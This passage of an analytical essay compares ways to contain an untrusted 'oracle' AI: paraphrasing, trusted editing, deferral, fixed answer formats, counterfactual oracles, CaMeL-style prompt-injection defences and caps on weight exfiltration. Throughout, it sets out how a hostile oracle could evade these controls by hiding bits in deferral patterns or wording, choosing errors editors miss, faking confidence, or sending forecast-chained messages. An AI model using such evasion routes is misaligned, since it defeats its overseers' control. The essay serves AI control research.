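This objection was reasonable at the time. No program could reliably restate an arbitrary paragraph without changing its meaning, and it was easy to assume that doing so would require something close to general intelligence. Language models have since been built that write fluently without being very capable in other ways.

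The dolphin experiment gives some evidence of this, since its paraphraser was a small model. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences that had passed the filter. But the researchers had already discarded the worst attempts, and no person checked the overall accuracy. The sentences were also simple, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects, and restating a new method of drug synthesis is much harder.

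A weak interpreter has some advantages. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* recommends a paraphraser that is too weak to read a hidden message and preserve it. A weak model is also less able to carry out a plan of its own, so its operators are in less danger if they have misjudged its loyalty. An interpreter can therefore be less dangerous than the oracle even if nobody fully understands how it works.

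The interpreter still has to read the oracle's answer, so the oracle has a chance to influence the interpreter. A passage that looks like part of the answer might cause the interpreter to copy certain words exactly or add a claim of its own. Operators can reduce this risk by allowing the interpreter only to write text and by having another trusted model compare the rewrite with the original. Testing can't rule out the risk, because the oracle may find inputs that the testers didn't think of.

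A weak interpreter may also not understand a technical passage. It can then copy the passage, which leaves the oracle's choices in place, or reword it and risk an error. For example, an interpreter that knew little about statistics might replace "a significant difference" with "an important difference", which means something else. This problem is likely to be worst for the answers people most need from an oracle.

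Language models therefore resolve much of the 2012 objection when the danger is a message hidden in the wording, but not when the danger is bad advice. To recognise bad advice on any subject, an interpreter would have to know nearly as much as the oracle.

### What an editor fails to correct

An editor has to judge whether the answer is right, as well as restate it. This can go wrong in machine translation, where people and programs often edit machine-made drafts. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a system in which one step marks the errors in a translation and another fixes them. The editing model has instructions to correct only the marked errors and leave everything else alone. If there are no marks, it returns the translation unchanged.

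Correcting only the errors found in a draft makes sense for translations, because a draft is usually mostly right and unnecessary changes can add mistakes. If operators edited an oracle's answers this way, any error that went unnoticed would reach the reader word for word.

Knowing where an error is doesn't always help an editor fix it. *QuickEdit* (2017) tested an automatic editor that received a machine translation with all the wrong words marked. In some tests, the editor also received the sentence in its original language. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches one by a person.

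In one German-to-English test, the editor raised the score from 27.4 to 34.6 when it could see the German original, but only to 29.3 when it couldn't, which is about a quarter of the improvement. In the other five tests, it achieved between 38% and 84% of the improvement without the original. An editor can often guess the right word from context, but a trusted model correcting an answer beyond its own knowledge may have only the context to go on.

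Human editors also do better when they know the subject. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. The groups were 16 experts in the field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics. On the texts both groups edited, the experts' versions were better, and the other group's versions were worse when the machine translation was worse.

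The comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers, so many of the experts already knew what the text should say, and four translators are too few to represent the profession. The result still suggests that skill with language is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. A weak but fluent trusted model is in much the same position as the translators.

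Even expert reviewers miss many errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors, according to the PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. The physicians presumably had the training to spot the errors, so they more likely read too quickly or trusted the drafts too much.

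Reviewers seem to do better when they can compare a draft with something they remember. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes an AI drafted from medical appointments. Clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, which they would have known from the appointment or the patient's records.

*For the record*, a review of similar tools in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians did much worse with the messages. One possible reason is that a misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, whereas an AI-written reply can be wrong and still read smoothly.

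The review also warns that omissions are particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. This is a serious problem for an editor of an oracle's answers. If the oracle recommends a compound without mentioning that it explodes when wet, every sentence in the answer may be true, and an editor that doesn't already know about the danger will find nothing to correct.

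A machine editor doesn't get tired or rush, so it may catch more of the mistakes it can recognise. But it faces a harder task than the doctors did. Their drafts contained accidental errors or ones researchers had planted, while a hostile oracle could choose the errors its editor was least likely to notice. An editor that catches 90% of ordinary mistakes might therefore catch almost none of the oracle's deliberate ones.

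### What deferral leaves to the oracle

Deferral gets around this problem, because the trusted model doesn't have to understand the oracle's answer in order to replace it.

In ordinary machine learning, a small, cheap model usually answers the easy questions and defers to a larger model on the hard ones. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains a program to predict which questions the small model will get wrong and the large one will get right, since only those are worth passing on. Operators who defer from an oracle to a weaker trusted model do the reverse, and in return for safety they lose the oracle's answers to questions that only it would get right. If they deferred on every question they would have no use for the oracle, so they have to choose when to defer.

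The rule for deciding when to use the trusted model's answer can give the oracle some influence back. Suppose the operators ask 100 questions and defer to the trusted model whenever the oracle's answer looks suspicious. If readers can tell which answers came from the trusted model, an oracle that controlled how suspicious it looked could send 100 bits through the pattern of deferrals. If the operators would stop using an oracle after more than five deferrals, it could still choose among about 79 million patterns, which is about 26 bits. Having the trusted model paraphrase all the other answers would make the pattern harder to see, because every answer would then be in the trusted model's words.

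The oracle could also use deferral to give bad advice. Suppose that compound 5 is dangerous, the trusted model wrongly rates it as the best one to test, and the oracle knows this. The oracle can write something suspicious so that the operators discard its answer and follow the trusted model's mistaken recommendation. It has then chosen which of the two answers they follow, even though they use none of its text, and it has avoided the risk of being corrected for recommending compound 5 itself.

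The operators can prevent this by using only the question to decide whether to defer, before the oracle answers. For example, they might defer on every question about handling chemicals. The oracle would then have no influence over which model answered, but the operators would have to accept its answers to all the other questions, including any that looked suspicious. They could instead withhold any answer that looked suspicious, but the oracle could then still choose which questions went unanswered, much as it could by replying "undetermined".

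## How much usefulness does each approach give up?

How much usefulness an oracle loses when it is controlled depends on what its operators want from it. A laboratory that wants to know which of 1,024 compounds to test needs only ten bits. A research group that wants a project plan might need 3,000 characters, which can carry more than 14,000 bits, and a software company that wants a new program often needs a longer answer still.

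With a ten-bit limit, the laboratory therefore loses only the oracle's reasons. Even with a five-bit limit, it would lose little. If exactly one compound works and the laboratory tests them in random order, it will need 512.5 tests on average. It could instead sort the compounds into 32 groups of 32 and ask the oracle which group to test first. If the oracle answers honestly, the average falls to 16.5 tests. The first five bits save 496 tests, and another five would save only 15.5 more. If the oracle lies, the laboratory wastes 32 tests and carries on with the other groups.

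Short answers work well here because people can list every possible answer and recognise the right one. A research group can't list every possible plan, and it may take years to find out whether a plan was good. Programs fall in between, since people can test a program but can't list all the programs they might want. With ten bits, an oracle could choose ten on/off settings for an existing program, but it couldn't write a new one.

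| Method | Compound | Research plan | Program | Main loss | Who or what the operators must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-bit list | The oracle's choice | A choice among plans people wrote | Settings for an existing program | Anything not on the list | The people who wrote and checked the list |
| Counterfactual oracle | A forecast for every compound | The plan people would have written | The program people would have written | Ideas beyond people's reach, and erased answers | The scoring system, and the oracle's indifference to later episodes |
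| Paraphrasing | The oracle's choice and reasons | The oracle's plan in other words | The oracle's program, rewritten | Precision, and sometimes correctness | The paraphraser, and the substance of the oracle's advice |
| Trusted editing | The oracle's choice, unless overruled | The oracle's plan with corrections | The oracle's program with corrections | Good ideas that the editor takes for errors | The editor's loyalty and its knowledge |
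| Deferral on every question | The trusted model's choice | The trusted model's plan | The trusted model's program | Everything only the oracle could do | The trusted model |

Yampolskiy's safe questions are a stricter version of the first row. Christiano's filter has no row because Christiano abandoned it.

The counterfactual oracle is more practical for the compounds than it may seem, because the laboratory doesn't have to test all 1,024 after an erasure. It can test one at random and reward the oracle only for the accuracy of that forecast. The oracle can't predict which compound the laboratory will pick, so it does best by forecasting all of them honestly.

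### What people would ask a restricted oracle

Armstrong's 2019 competition provides some evidence of how much people could do with these designs. *Contest* required each entrant to say how long an episode would last and how the operators would calculate the reward by the end of it. For a low-bandwidth oracle, the possible answers also had to come from a fairly short list. Armstrong acknowledged that these rules made the oracles less useful, because operators could no longer ask whatever they liked or hold long discussions to clarify what they meant.

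Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. William_S's idea, which shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions, suits the research group quite well. The group writes its own plan and lists possible objections to it. The oracle picks one objection, and the group picks another at random. The group spends a fixed period thinking about both, then rewards the oracle if its choice was more useful. With 64 objections, the answer carries only six bits, but it could save the group from a fatal mistake. However, the oracle can't raise an objection that nobody listed.

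Another entry would similarly have the oracle name a line of code and a type of bug for experts to check. With 10,000 lines and 16 types of bug, the answer takes about 17 bits. The company would have to write its own program, but finding a serious bug is often harder than fixing it.

Wei Dai shared the same prize for a proposal to predict crime. The oracle gives map coordinates and a type of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, and the oracle's reward grows with the seriousness of the crime they uncover. This oracle is much less restricted than the word "low-bandwidth" suggests. If the coordinates pick out a ten-metre square anywhere on land, and there are 16 types of place, the answer carries about 44 bits, enough for nine characters of plain text. Rewarding seriousness directly also lacks the protection against extreme outcomes that rewarding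 rank would give.

Dai also won the $350 prize for counterfactual questions. One of Dai's entries asks the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum over some future period, as they would be if nobody saw the prediction. After an erasure, a program compares the prediction with the posts that readers rated highest. Armstrong thought that all the best counterfactual entries, like this one, had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

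A research group could use the same method to get the plan it would have written after six months of work. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, the group does less than two days of work per question on average. But it has to be willing to do the full six months of work after an erasure, so it can't ask for the result of a project it could never carry out. It also gets no ideas that its own members wouldn't have had, which is a large loss if the oracle is much cleverer than they are.

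Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for finding a flaw in this kind of question. cousin_it had proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that the operators would write to their past selves a week later. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message, and an honest oracle would predict it. A week leaves little time for a takeover, but if the operators consult a second oracle during that week, its answer may contain a message from the week after, and so on. A chain of 520 such forecasts could carry a message back from ten years ahead.

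One remedy from the discussion gives up fairly little usefulness. After an erasure, the operators would stop using oracles until the forecast period ends. If forecasts are weekly and one in a hundred is erased, they would lose about one week of use in a hundred. Other organisations with oracles would probably have to follow the same rule.

Nobody tested any of these entries, so the contest is evidence of what people can think to ask an oracle, but not of how well it would answer. Most of the useful low-bandwidth entries direct people's attention to one item among many, which is valuable but still leaves people to do the work.

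### What a fixed format costs

A narrow answer could also be less accurate than an unrestricted one, because the model has to fit its answer into a format. Experiments on language models give some idea of the size of this effect, though they mostly test JSON, a format that divides text into labelled fields so that programs can read it. JSON doesn't limit bandwidth much, since a field can contain a whole essay, but the experiments do show what happens when a model can't write as it normally would.

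Experiments in 2024 found that such formats made models reason less accurately. More recent work suggests the loss of accuracy depends mainly on the model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. The six models with downloadable weights lost between 1 and 7 percentage points of accuracy on average when the instructions asked for a format. Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average.

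The same models also wrote worse prose in a fixed format. When Lee and colleagues asked five models for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, an AI judge's quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had probably got worse. An oracle's research plan could get worse in the same way even if the format had room for all its content.

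Strong models can lose accuracy too, if the problem is hard enough. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested 100 difficult competition problems in mathematics:

| Model | Free reasoning | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

On easy school mathematics, the form changed no model's score by more than four points. On a contest harder than the one in the table, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

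Much of Haiku's loss with Fan's form came from reaching its length limit, which may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same model. The form was long, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and Haiku often reached the limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini's loss remained even with a limit four times as long.

Operators can avoid most of this loss, because they only need to restrict what leaves the box. The oracle can reason at any length inside it and then give a ten-bit answer. When Fan let Haiku solve the problems in prose before filling in the form, its score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, close to the 89.0% it scored with no form. In the reasoning tests by Lee and colleagues, answering freely and then reformatting did significantly better than a one-step formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons, and significantly worse in two.

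An oracle with no room to reason would give poor advice. In another of Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini had to submit its answer by filling in a program's inputs. It usually left out its reasoning steps, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format does more harm than only asking for it. Software enforces a format by blocking any text that would break the rules. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, while only asking for it lowered them little. But Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss in their open models came from the request.

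In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the instructions differed as well as the enforcement. They tested eleven models with the instructions and required format held constant, and found that enforcement did no harm and often helped. To see how it could help with the compounds, suppose a model names the right compound with probability 0.6, a wrong one in the collection with probability 0.3, and one outside the collection with probability 0.1. If the software blocks compounds outside the collection and rescales the other probabilities, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%.

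This works only if the right answer is on the list. If the best compound isn't among the 1,024, the software will block it and the oracle will have to choose a worse one. The argument also holds only if enforcement doesn't disrupt the model's reasoning. Such disruption may be why some models still lose accuracy in practice. Operators would have to measure the effect on their own oracle.

Fixed formats may be a bigger problem for the trusted model, which is usually weaker. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may give a wrong answer in a valid format. A completed form can look more reliable than it is. That is another reason to have the oracle fill in the form and the trusted model write the prose.

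### What paraphrasing costs

Paraphrasing lets through much more information than a short list of allowed answers, but it can change the meaning of the oracle's answer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings. Another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Most models made claims sound stronger more often than weaker.

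Such changes matter in a research plan. If the oracle writes that a compound "may damage the liver" and the paraphraser changes this to "damages the liver", the group might drop a promising drug. If "this method might work" becomes "this method works", the group might not prepare an alternative.

The problem was smaller in longer texts. When models rewrote or summarised whole scientific abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and claims became stronger at least three times as often as they became weaker. At that rate, six to ten claims in a 40-claim plan might sound either more certain or less certain than in the oracle's original answer. These figures are approximate, because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, and the method for measuring certainty in long texts has had less testing than the one for single sentences.

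Telling the paraphraser to preserve meaning and certainty reduced the share of altered sentences only from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over the five models. Larger models were not consistently better. Operators could ask the oracle to state its confidence as a number, which a simple program could copy into the final text. That would let a few extra bits through, but it seems worthwhile for the most important claims.

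Paraphrasing can also harm a model's reasoning if the model has to continue from the paraphrase. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took reasoning that had led nine models to correct answers, changed it partway through, and let each model continue. They tried seven kinds of change, including random characters, false facts and text from Wikipedia. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although the models usually still reached the right answer.

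The likely reason is that the paraphraser removed expressions of doubt such as "wait, let me check". About 15% of the sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt. After paraphrasing, the models continued in the more confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences, and several stopped much sooner. A separate AI judge rated 92% to 98% of the paraphrases equivalent in meaning to the originals.

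It is therefore better to paraphrase an oracle's finished answer than its unfinished work. This is easy if the oracle answers one question at a time, but harder for an AI agent that writes notes, reads them back and continues over many steps. Repeated rewriting adds to this difficulty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models rephrased 30 news documents up to 100 times, and the texts steadily lost factual accuracy.

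Rewriting is riskier for programs than for prose, because one wrong symbol can change what a program does. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested how well six models could rewrite short Python programs to make them faster or simpler without changing their behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer ran each original and its new version on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites they could analyse, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original. The best model, GPT-4o, changed the behaviour in 19% of cases, and the worst did so in 35%.

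The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of these 933 faults. If the software company threw away every rewrite that failed its tests, about 7% of those it kept would still behave differently. *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports a similar problem. The best model's rewrites passed the tests 80.8% of the time.

Paraphrasing a program today probably loses less usefulness than these experiments suggest. Most of the models are old, and making a program faster requires deeper changes than rewording it. The company could have an ordinary tool rename the variables and standardise the layout, which would remove many of the oracle's free choices with almost no risk of breaking the program. For deeper rewrites, it could run the same comparison as Dristi and Dwyer, but it would have to run the oracle's original program in a secure environment.

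### Which answers to replace

Deferral avoids the errors that rewriting introduces, but it costs the operators the oracle's own answer. That cost is easy to calculate if the operators choose at random which answers to replace. Suppose an oracle's answers are worth 100 points each, and a trusted model's answers are worth 60 on average. If the operators replace a fifth of the oracle's answers, the average value is:

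0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92

Replacing half the answers would give a score of 80, and replacing all of them would give 60. Random deferral always produces a straight line between the two models' scores, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses that line as the baseline for judging better methods.

Deferring a fifth of the questions to the trusted model can leave usefulness unchanged if the right questions are chosen. Suppose the oracle's answers are worth 100 points each, and the trusted model matches it on 50 of 100 questions but scores only 20 points on each of the others. The trusted model's average is still 60, but no points are lost if all 20 deferred questions come from the 50 it answers as well as the oracle.

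| Which 20 answers the operators replace | Average value |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 92 |
| Only answers to questions where the trusted model is as good | 100 |
| Only answers to questions where the trusted model is weak | 84 |

The choice of which answers to replace matters even more if some of them are harmful. Suppose the oracle sabotages ten answers out of 100, and each does 1,000 points of damage. The average value of its answers is then −10. Replacing a random fifth of the answers raises the average to only 4, because about eight of the harmful ones remain. Replacing only the ten harmful answers would raise it to 96.

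Machine learning researchers have studied two versions of this choice. In one, called selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough. A risk-coverage curve plots the model's error rate against the share of questions it answers. A model that ranks its answers well by confidence makes few errors on the ones it is surest about.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows that passing a small model's least confident answers to a larger model doesn't always improve accuracy. One version of the small model was right 94.1% of the time alone. When it passed the 10% of questions where its confidence was lowest to Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, the combined accuracy fell to 92.9%, because Gemma 4 answered fewer of those questions correctly than the small model had. Another version improved slightly, from 79.6% to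 80.0%.

In learning to defer, the program that makes the choice also accounts for how well the other model is likely to do. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) traces the method to work in 2018 and 2020. The paper's simple rule is to consult an expert when the expected reduction in error exceeds the expert's fee.

Operators should defer to a trusted model instead of using an oracle's answer when the reduction in expected harm outweighs the loss in quality. Suppose an honest oracle answer is worth 100 points, a sabotaged one does 1,000 points of damage, and the trusted model's answer is worth t points. The operators should then defer if the probability of sabotage is above (100 − t) / 1,100. This threshold is about 0.5% if the trusted answer is worth 95 points, and about 7% if it is worth only 20. So they should defer readily on questions the trusted model handles well, and keep the oracle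 for questions where the oracle's answer would be much better.

In practice, it is hard to learn a good rule for choosing which model should answer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tested ways of choosing among five models that predict the type of forest on a piece of land. Choosing the best model for each question would have given the right answer 94.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the best single model. But every method tested except the paper's own did worse than a single classifier with no deferral, and one deferred on every question.

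A hostile oracle could also report high confidence in the answers it had sabotaged. It would be safer for operators to rely on the trusted model's confidence and use its answers where that confidence is highest. This would keep most of the value if the trusted model's confidence matches its accuracy. But it would not catch sabotaged answers to difficult questions, where the oracle is most useful and the operators are least able to check it.

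### What developers would accept

Developers may reject even an effective method if it costs too much. Babcock and colleagues sorted methods of containing an AI into three levels in 2017:

| Level | What it demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple, convenient measures that developers will readily adopt | Firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes |
| Medium | Modest costs that stay within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the AI from learning about its researchers between runs, outside supervision in real time, specialised hardware |
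| Heavy | Strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent AI couldn't get round it | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, fully encrypted computation, a very inaccessible data centre |

They predicted that heavy containment would "likely be out of bounds" for competing developers, because anyone who used it would fall behind. They expected responsible developers who knew their AI might reach human level to accept medium containment. They also warned that researchers might disable a security measure that got in the way of their work, so a very strict method could protect less than a moderate one.

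The use of AI agents in 2026 fits the prediction about heavy containment. Lee and colleagues describe fixed formats as the default way to connect language models to other software, including in systems of agents. Dristi and Dwyer report that companies are adding agents that rewrite code to their automated testing and release process. Such an agent may edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again many times before anyone looks at the result. Limiting it to a few yes-or-no answers would make it useless for this work.

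It is less clear that developers have accepted medium containment. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can fail to achieve even the isolation it intends. Competition could be a reason, but so could the difficulty of isolating a complex system.

Paraphrasing and editing would probably count as medium containment. Each requires a second, trusted model to read and write about as much text as the oracle produces. This might double the cost if the two models were equally expensive, and would add less if the trusted model were cheaper. Rewriting also adds delay, which could matter more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, but developers could save time by rewriting only the text that leaves the agent's workspace.

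Short lists of allowed answers can be practical for some questions. A drug company that uses agents for most of its work could isolate its most capable and least trusted model and ask it only which group of compounds to test first. A five-bit answer would save the company hundreds of tests, and a competitor would gain little by asking its own model for a full page instead.

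## Which of the older ideas have come back, and in what form?

Several practices of 2025 and 2026 closely resemble proposals from the oracle papers. Some AI assistants pass on only certain kinds of data, as a defense against planted instructions. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models. Mathematicians accept proofs written by AI after simple programs have checked them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that only answers questions.

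A resemblance doesn't show that one idea came from the other, since people with similar problems often find similar solutions. Most of the newer work traces its ideas to computer security, software testing or the theory of computation, not to the literature on oracles.

### Fixed formats against planted instructions

An AI assistant that can send emails and open files also reads web pages and messages from strangers. Someone can plant an instruction in that text, such as "forward the user's files to this address", and the assistant may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

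The programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. One plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't act. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this stops untrusted text from changing the plan, but not from changing the data that the plan uses. CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, adds a check on the data.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a sales report to a client whose address is in some meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

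1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the client's address and sends the report there.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not an AI, runs the plan.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy examines the action, the data and the tags, and either allows or denies it.

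If a stranger has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may follow it. But the model can only return a value, so the worst it can do here is supply the stranger's address. The policy can then block the email, because the address came from a file that outsiders can edit and the report is meant only for certain readers.

This protection reduces performance fairly little. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security in a standard test of AI assistants, while an unprotected system solved 84%.

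*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design that is closer to an oracle with a fixed answer format. The quarantined model may send the model that acts only a few types of data, such as whole numbers, and never free text. The designer of each assistant chooses which types to allow.

Armstrong's formats and these data types both prevent an untrusted source from writing whatever it likes, but they let through different amounts of information. Armstrong's strictest format allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", while a whole number can be as long as the sender wants. A number of 144 digits could encode any message of 100 characters. Restricting the source to a number works against prompt injection because the acting model receives no instruction to obey, but it wouldn't stop an oracle from sending a message to an accomplice who could decode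 it. To limit this, a designer could allow only whole numbers from one to eight, which would cut the channel to three bits.

Neither design ensures that the data is true. If a hotel's web page misleads the quarantined model into reporting a room price of $50 when the real price is $150, the assistant may book the wrong hotel even though the number is in a valid format. Similarly, a fixed format doesn't stop an oracle from giving bad advice.

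The recurring terms in this work come from computer security. *Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes its method as a variant of privilege separation, the older practice of dividing a program into parts with different powers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with FlowCaml, a programming language that controls where information can go, and finds CaMeL weaker in one respect. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python that lets a program change course when an error occurs, which makes it hard to guarantee where information flows. For example, if a plan stops whenever a secret number is negative, anyone who sees it stop learns one bit about the number. Lampson's service leaked data through locked files in much the same way.

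*ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate between AI agents with a hard information limit of log2 3 bits, the same number Armstrong gives for an oracle with three possible replies. Any device with three possible outcomes has this limit, so the match is no evidence of a connection between the two.

These defences could still help an oracle's operators. One copy of the trusted model could read the oracle's answer and pass only choices from a fixed list to a second copy, which would write the explanation. Instructions planted in the answer would then not reach the second copy.

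### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a cap on the flow of data out of the computers that hold its models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic introduced the cap and more than 100 other security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

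The cap on outgoing data works because weights take up far more space than text. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and only ten gigabytes can be sent out each day, stealing them would take at least 100 days, even if the thief used the entire daily allowance. The unusual traffic would also give the company a good chance of noticing. Anthropic called its cap "preliminary" and expected to tighten it over time.

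Limiting outgoing data to prevent the theft of a model's weights applies the rule for a low-bandwidth oracle on a much larger scale. In both cases, the operators keep outgoing information below the size of the smallest message that could do the harm they fear. Nobody knows how to measure that size, K, for an oracle, but for stolen weights it is roughly the size of the file, or about eight trillion bits for one terabyte. This may be the main reason limits on outgoing data have become practical while limits on persuasion have not.

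The same cap does not prevent persuasion, because ten gigabytes can hold more than three million pages of 3,000 characters each, and a single page might be enough to mislead an operator.

The attackers Anthropic lists are all people, such as criminal groups, corporate spies and employees with basic access. Anthropic does not intend these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. The cap would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer, because the limit applies regardless of the sender. Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which would make its data centres more like Armstrong's box.

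A thief could also hide parts of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025) estimate that checking answers against what the model should have produced could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) cautions that such checks don't prevent the theft of small secrets. A 64-bit encryption key would fit in a few answers even at a very slow rate.

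Anthropic says it took most of its new measures from established practice, but describes the cap as a "more unique, experimental control". It doesn't present the cap as derived from the low-bandwidth oracle. The two ideas are probably similar because two groups applied the same arithmetic to different dangers.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Work on these caps has also produced something close to a yes-or-no oracle. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) wanted to compress the text leaving a data centre as much as possible, so that operators could set a stricter cap. If operators could shrink all outgoing text to 3% of its size, they could lower the cap to 3% of its previous level, and a theft that used to take one day would take at least 33 days.

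Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, tries to solve a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus, a larger and more capable model, answers them. Haiku then revises its solution. Only ten bits of Opus's output leave the data centre, and the user reads only what Haiku wrote.

This arrangement combines the two families of proposals by limiting the capable model to ten bits and having a weaker model write the text. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could arrange its models in layers, with stricter limits on more capable ones.

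The main result sounds impressive. On easier tests, Haiku corrected between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus could solve. On harder tests it corrected between 7% and 38%. However, the 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Haiku may have corrected many mistakes simply because it had another chance to think. The experimenters tested this by having Haiku answer its own questions:

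| Test | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Short programs | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Very hard questions from many fields | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

In all five rows, Haiku writes the final solution. The first two columns of results show how much Opus's ten bits added. The gain was about nine points in geometry but less than two for short programs and the very hard questions. In competition mathematics, Haiku did better without Opus. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered, which an oracle facing a new problem could not.

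The last column shows the results when Opus writes the questions, a version meant to simulate a future small model that asks better ones. This version doesn't keep to the ten-bit limit, because Haiku reads Opus's questions, and a question can carry as much information as an answer.

The competition problems show how much Haiku's results depend on the questions it asks. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to convey it. Since Opus could solve these problems, Haiku could have found the right number in ten replies by asking "Is the answer at least 500?" and then continuing to halve the range. But Haiku asked about the steps in its own reasoning, and corrected only 6.9% of its mistakes.

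The transcripts contain similar failures. Haiku sometimes asked whether to add notes about data types to a program that had a bug, and never asked about the bug. In one algebra problem, Opus confirmed every step Haiku asked about, but Haiku had set up the problem incorrectly and never asked about the setup. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced only small and inconsistent gains. In 31% of the successful corrections, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku seems to have found its mistake by checking its own work.

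Rinberg and colleagues propose, but did not test, a variant that would avoid the need for good questions. The small model writes N solutions and the large model picks the best one, which takes log2 N bits, or five bits for 32 solutions. This is almost exactly a low-bandwidth oracle that chooses from a list of answers written by a trusted model. A hostile Opus could choose the worst of the 32 solutions, but it couldn't add anything to that solution.

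The experiment also weakens the idea that a few bits can carry only a little meaning. Two parties that share a language model need to send only how their message differs from what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief could use the same method to get more secret information out per bit. An oracle and an accomplice who shared a model would have the same advantage.

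The experimenters trace their method to Twenty Questions and to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier learns whether a claim is true by questioning a powerful prover. They take the idea of limiting outgoing data from security work of 2024 and 2025, including a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, first author of *AI Control*. That work was meant to protect model weights, so its resemblance to a yes-or-no oracle is a by-product.

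### Proofs that a program can check

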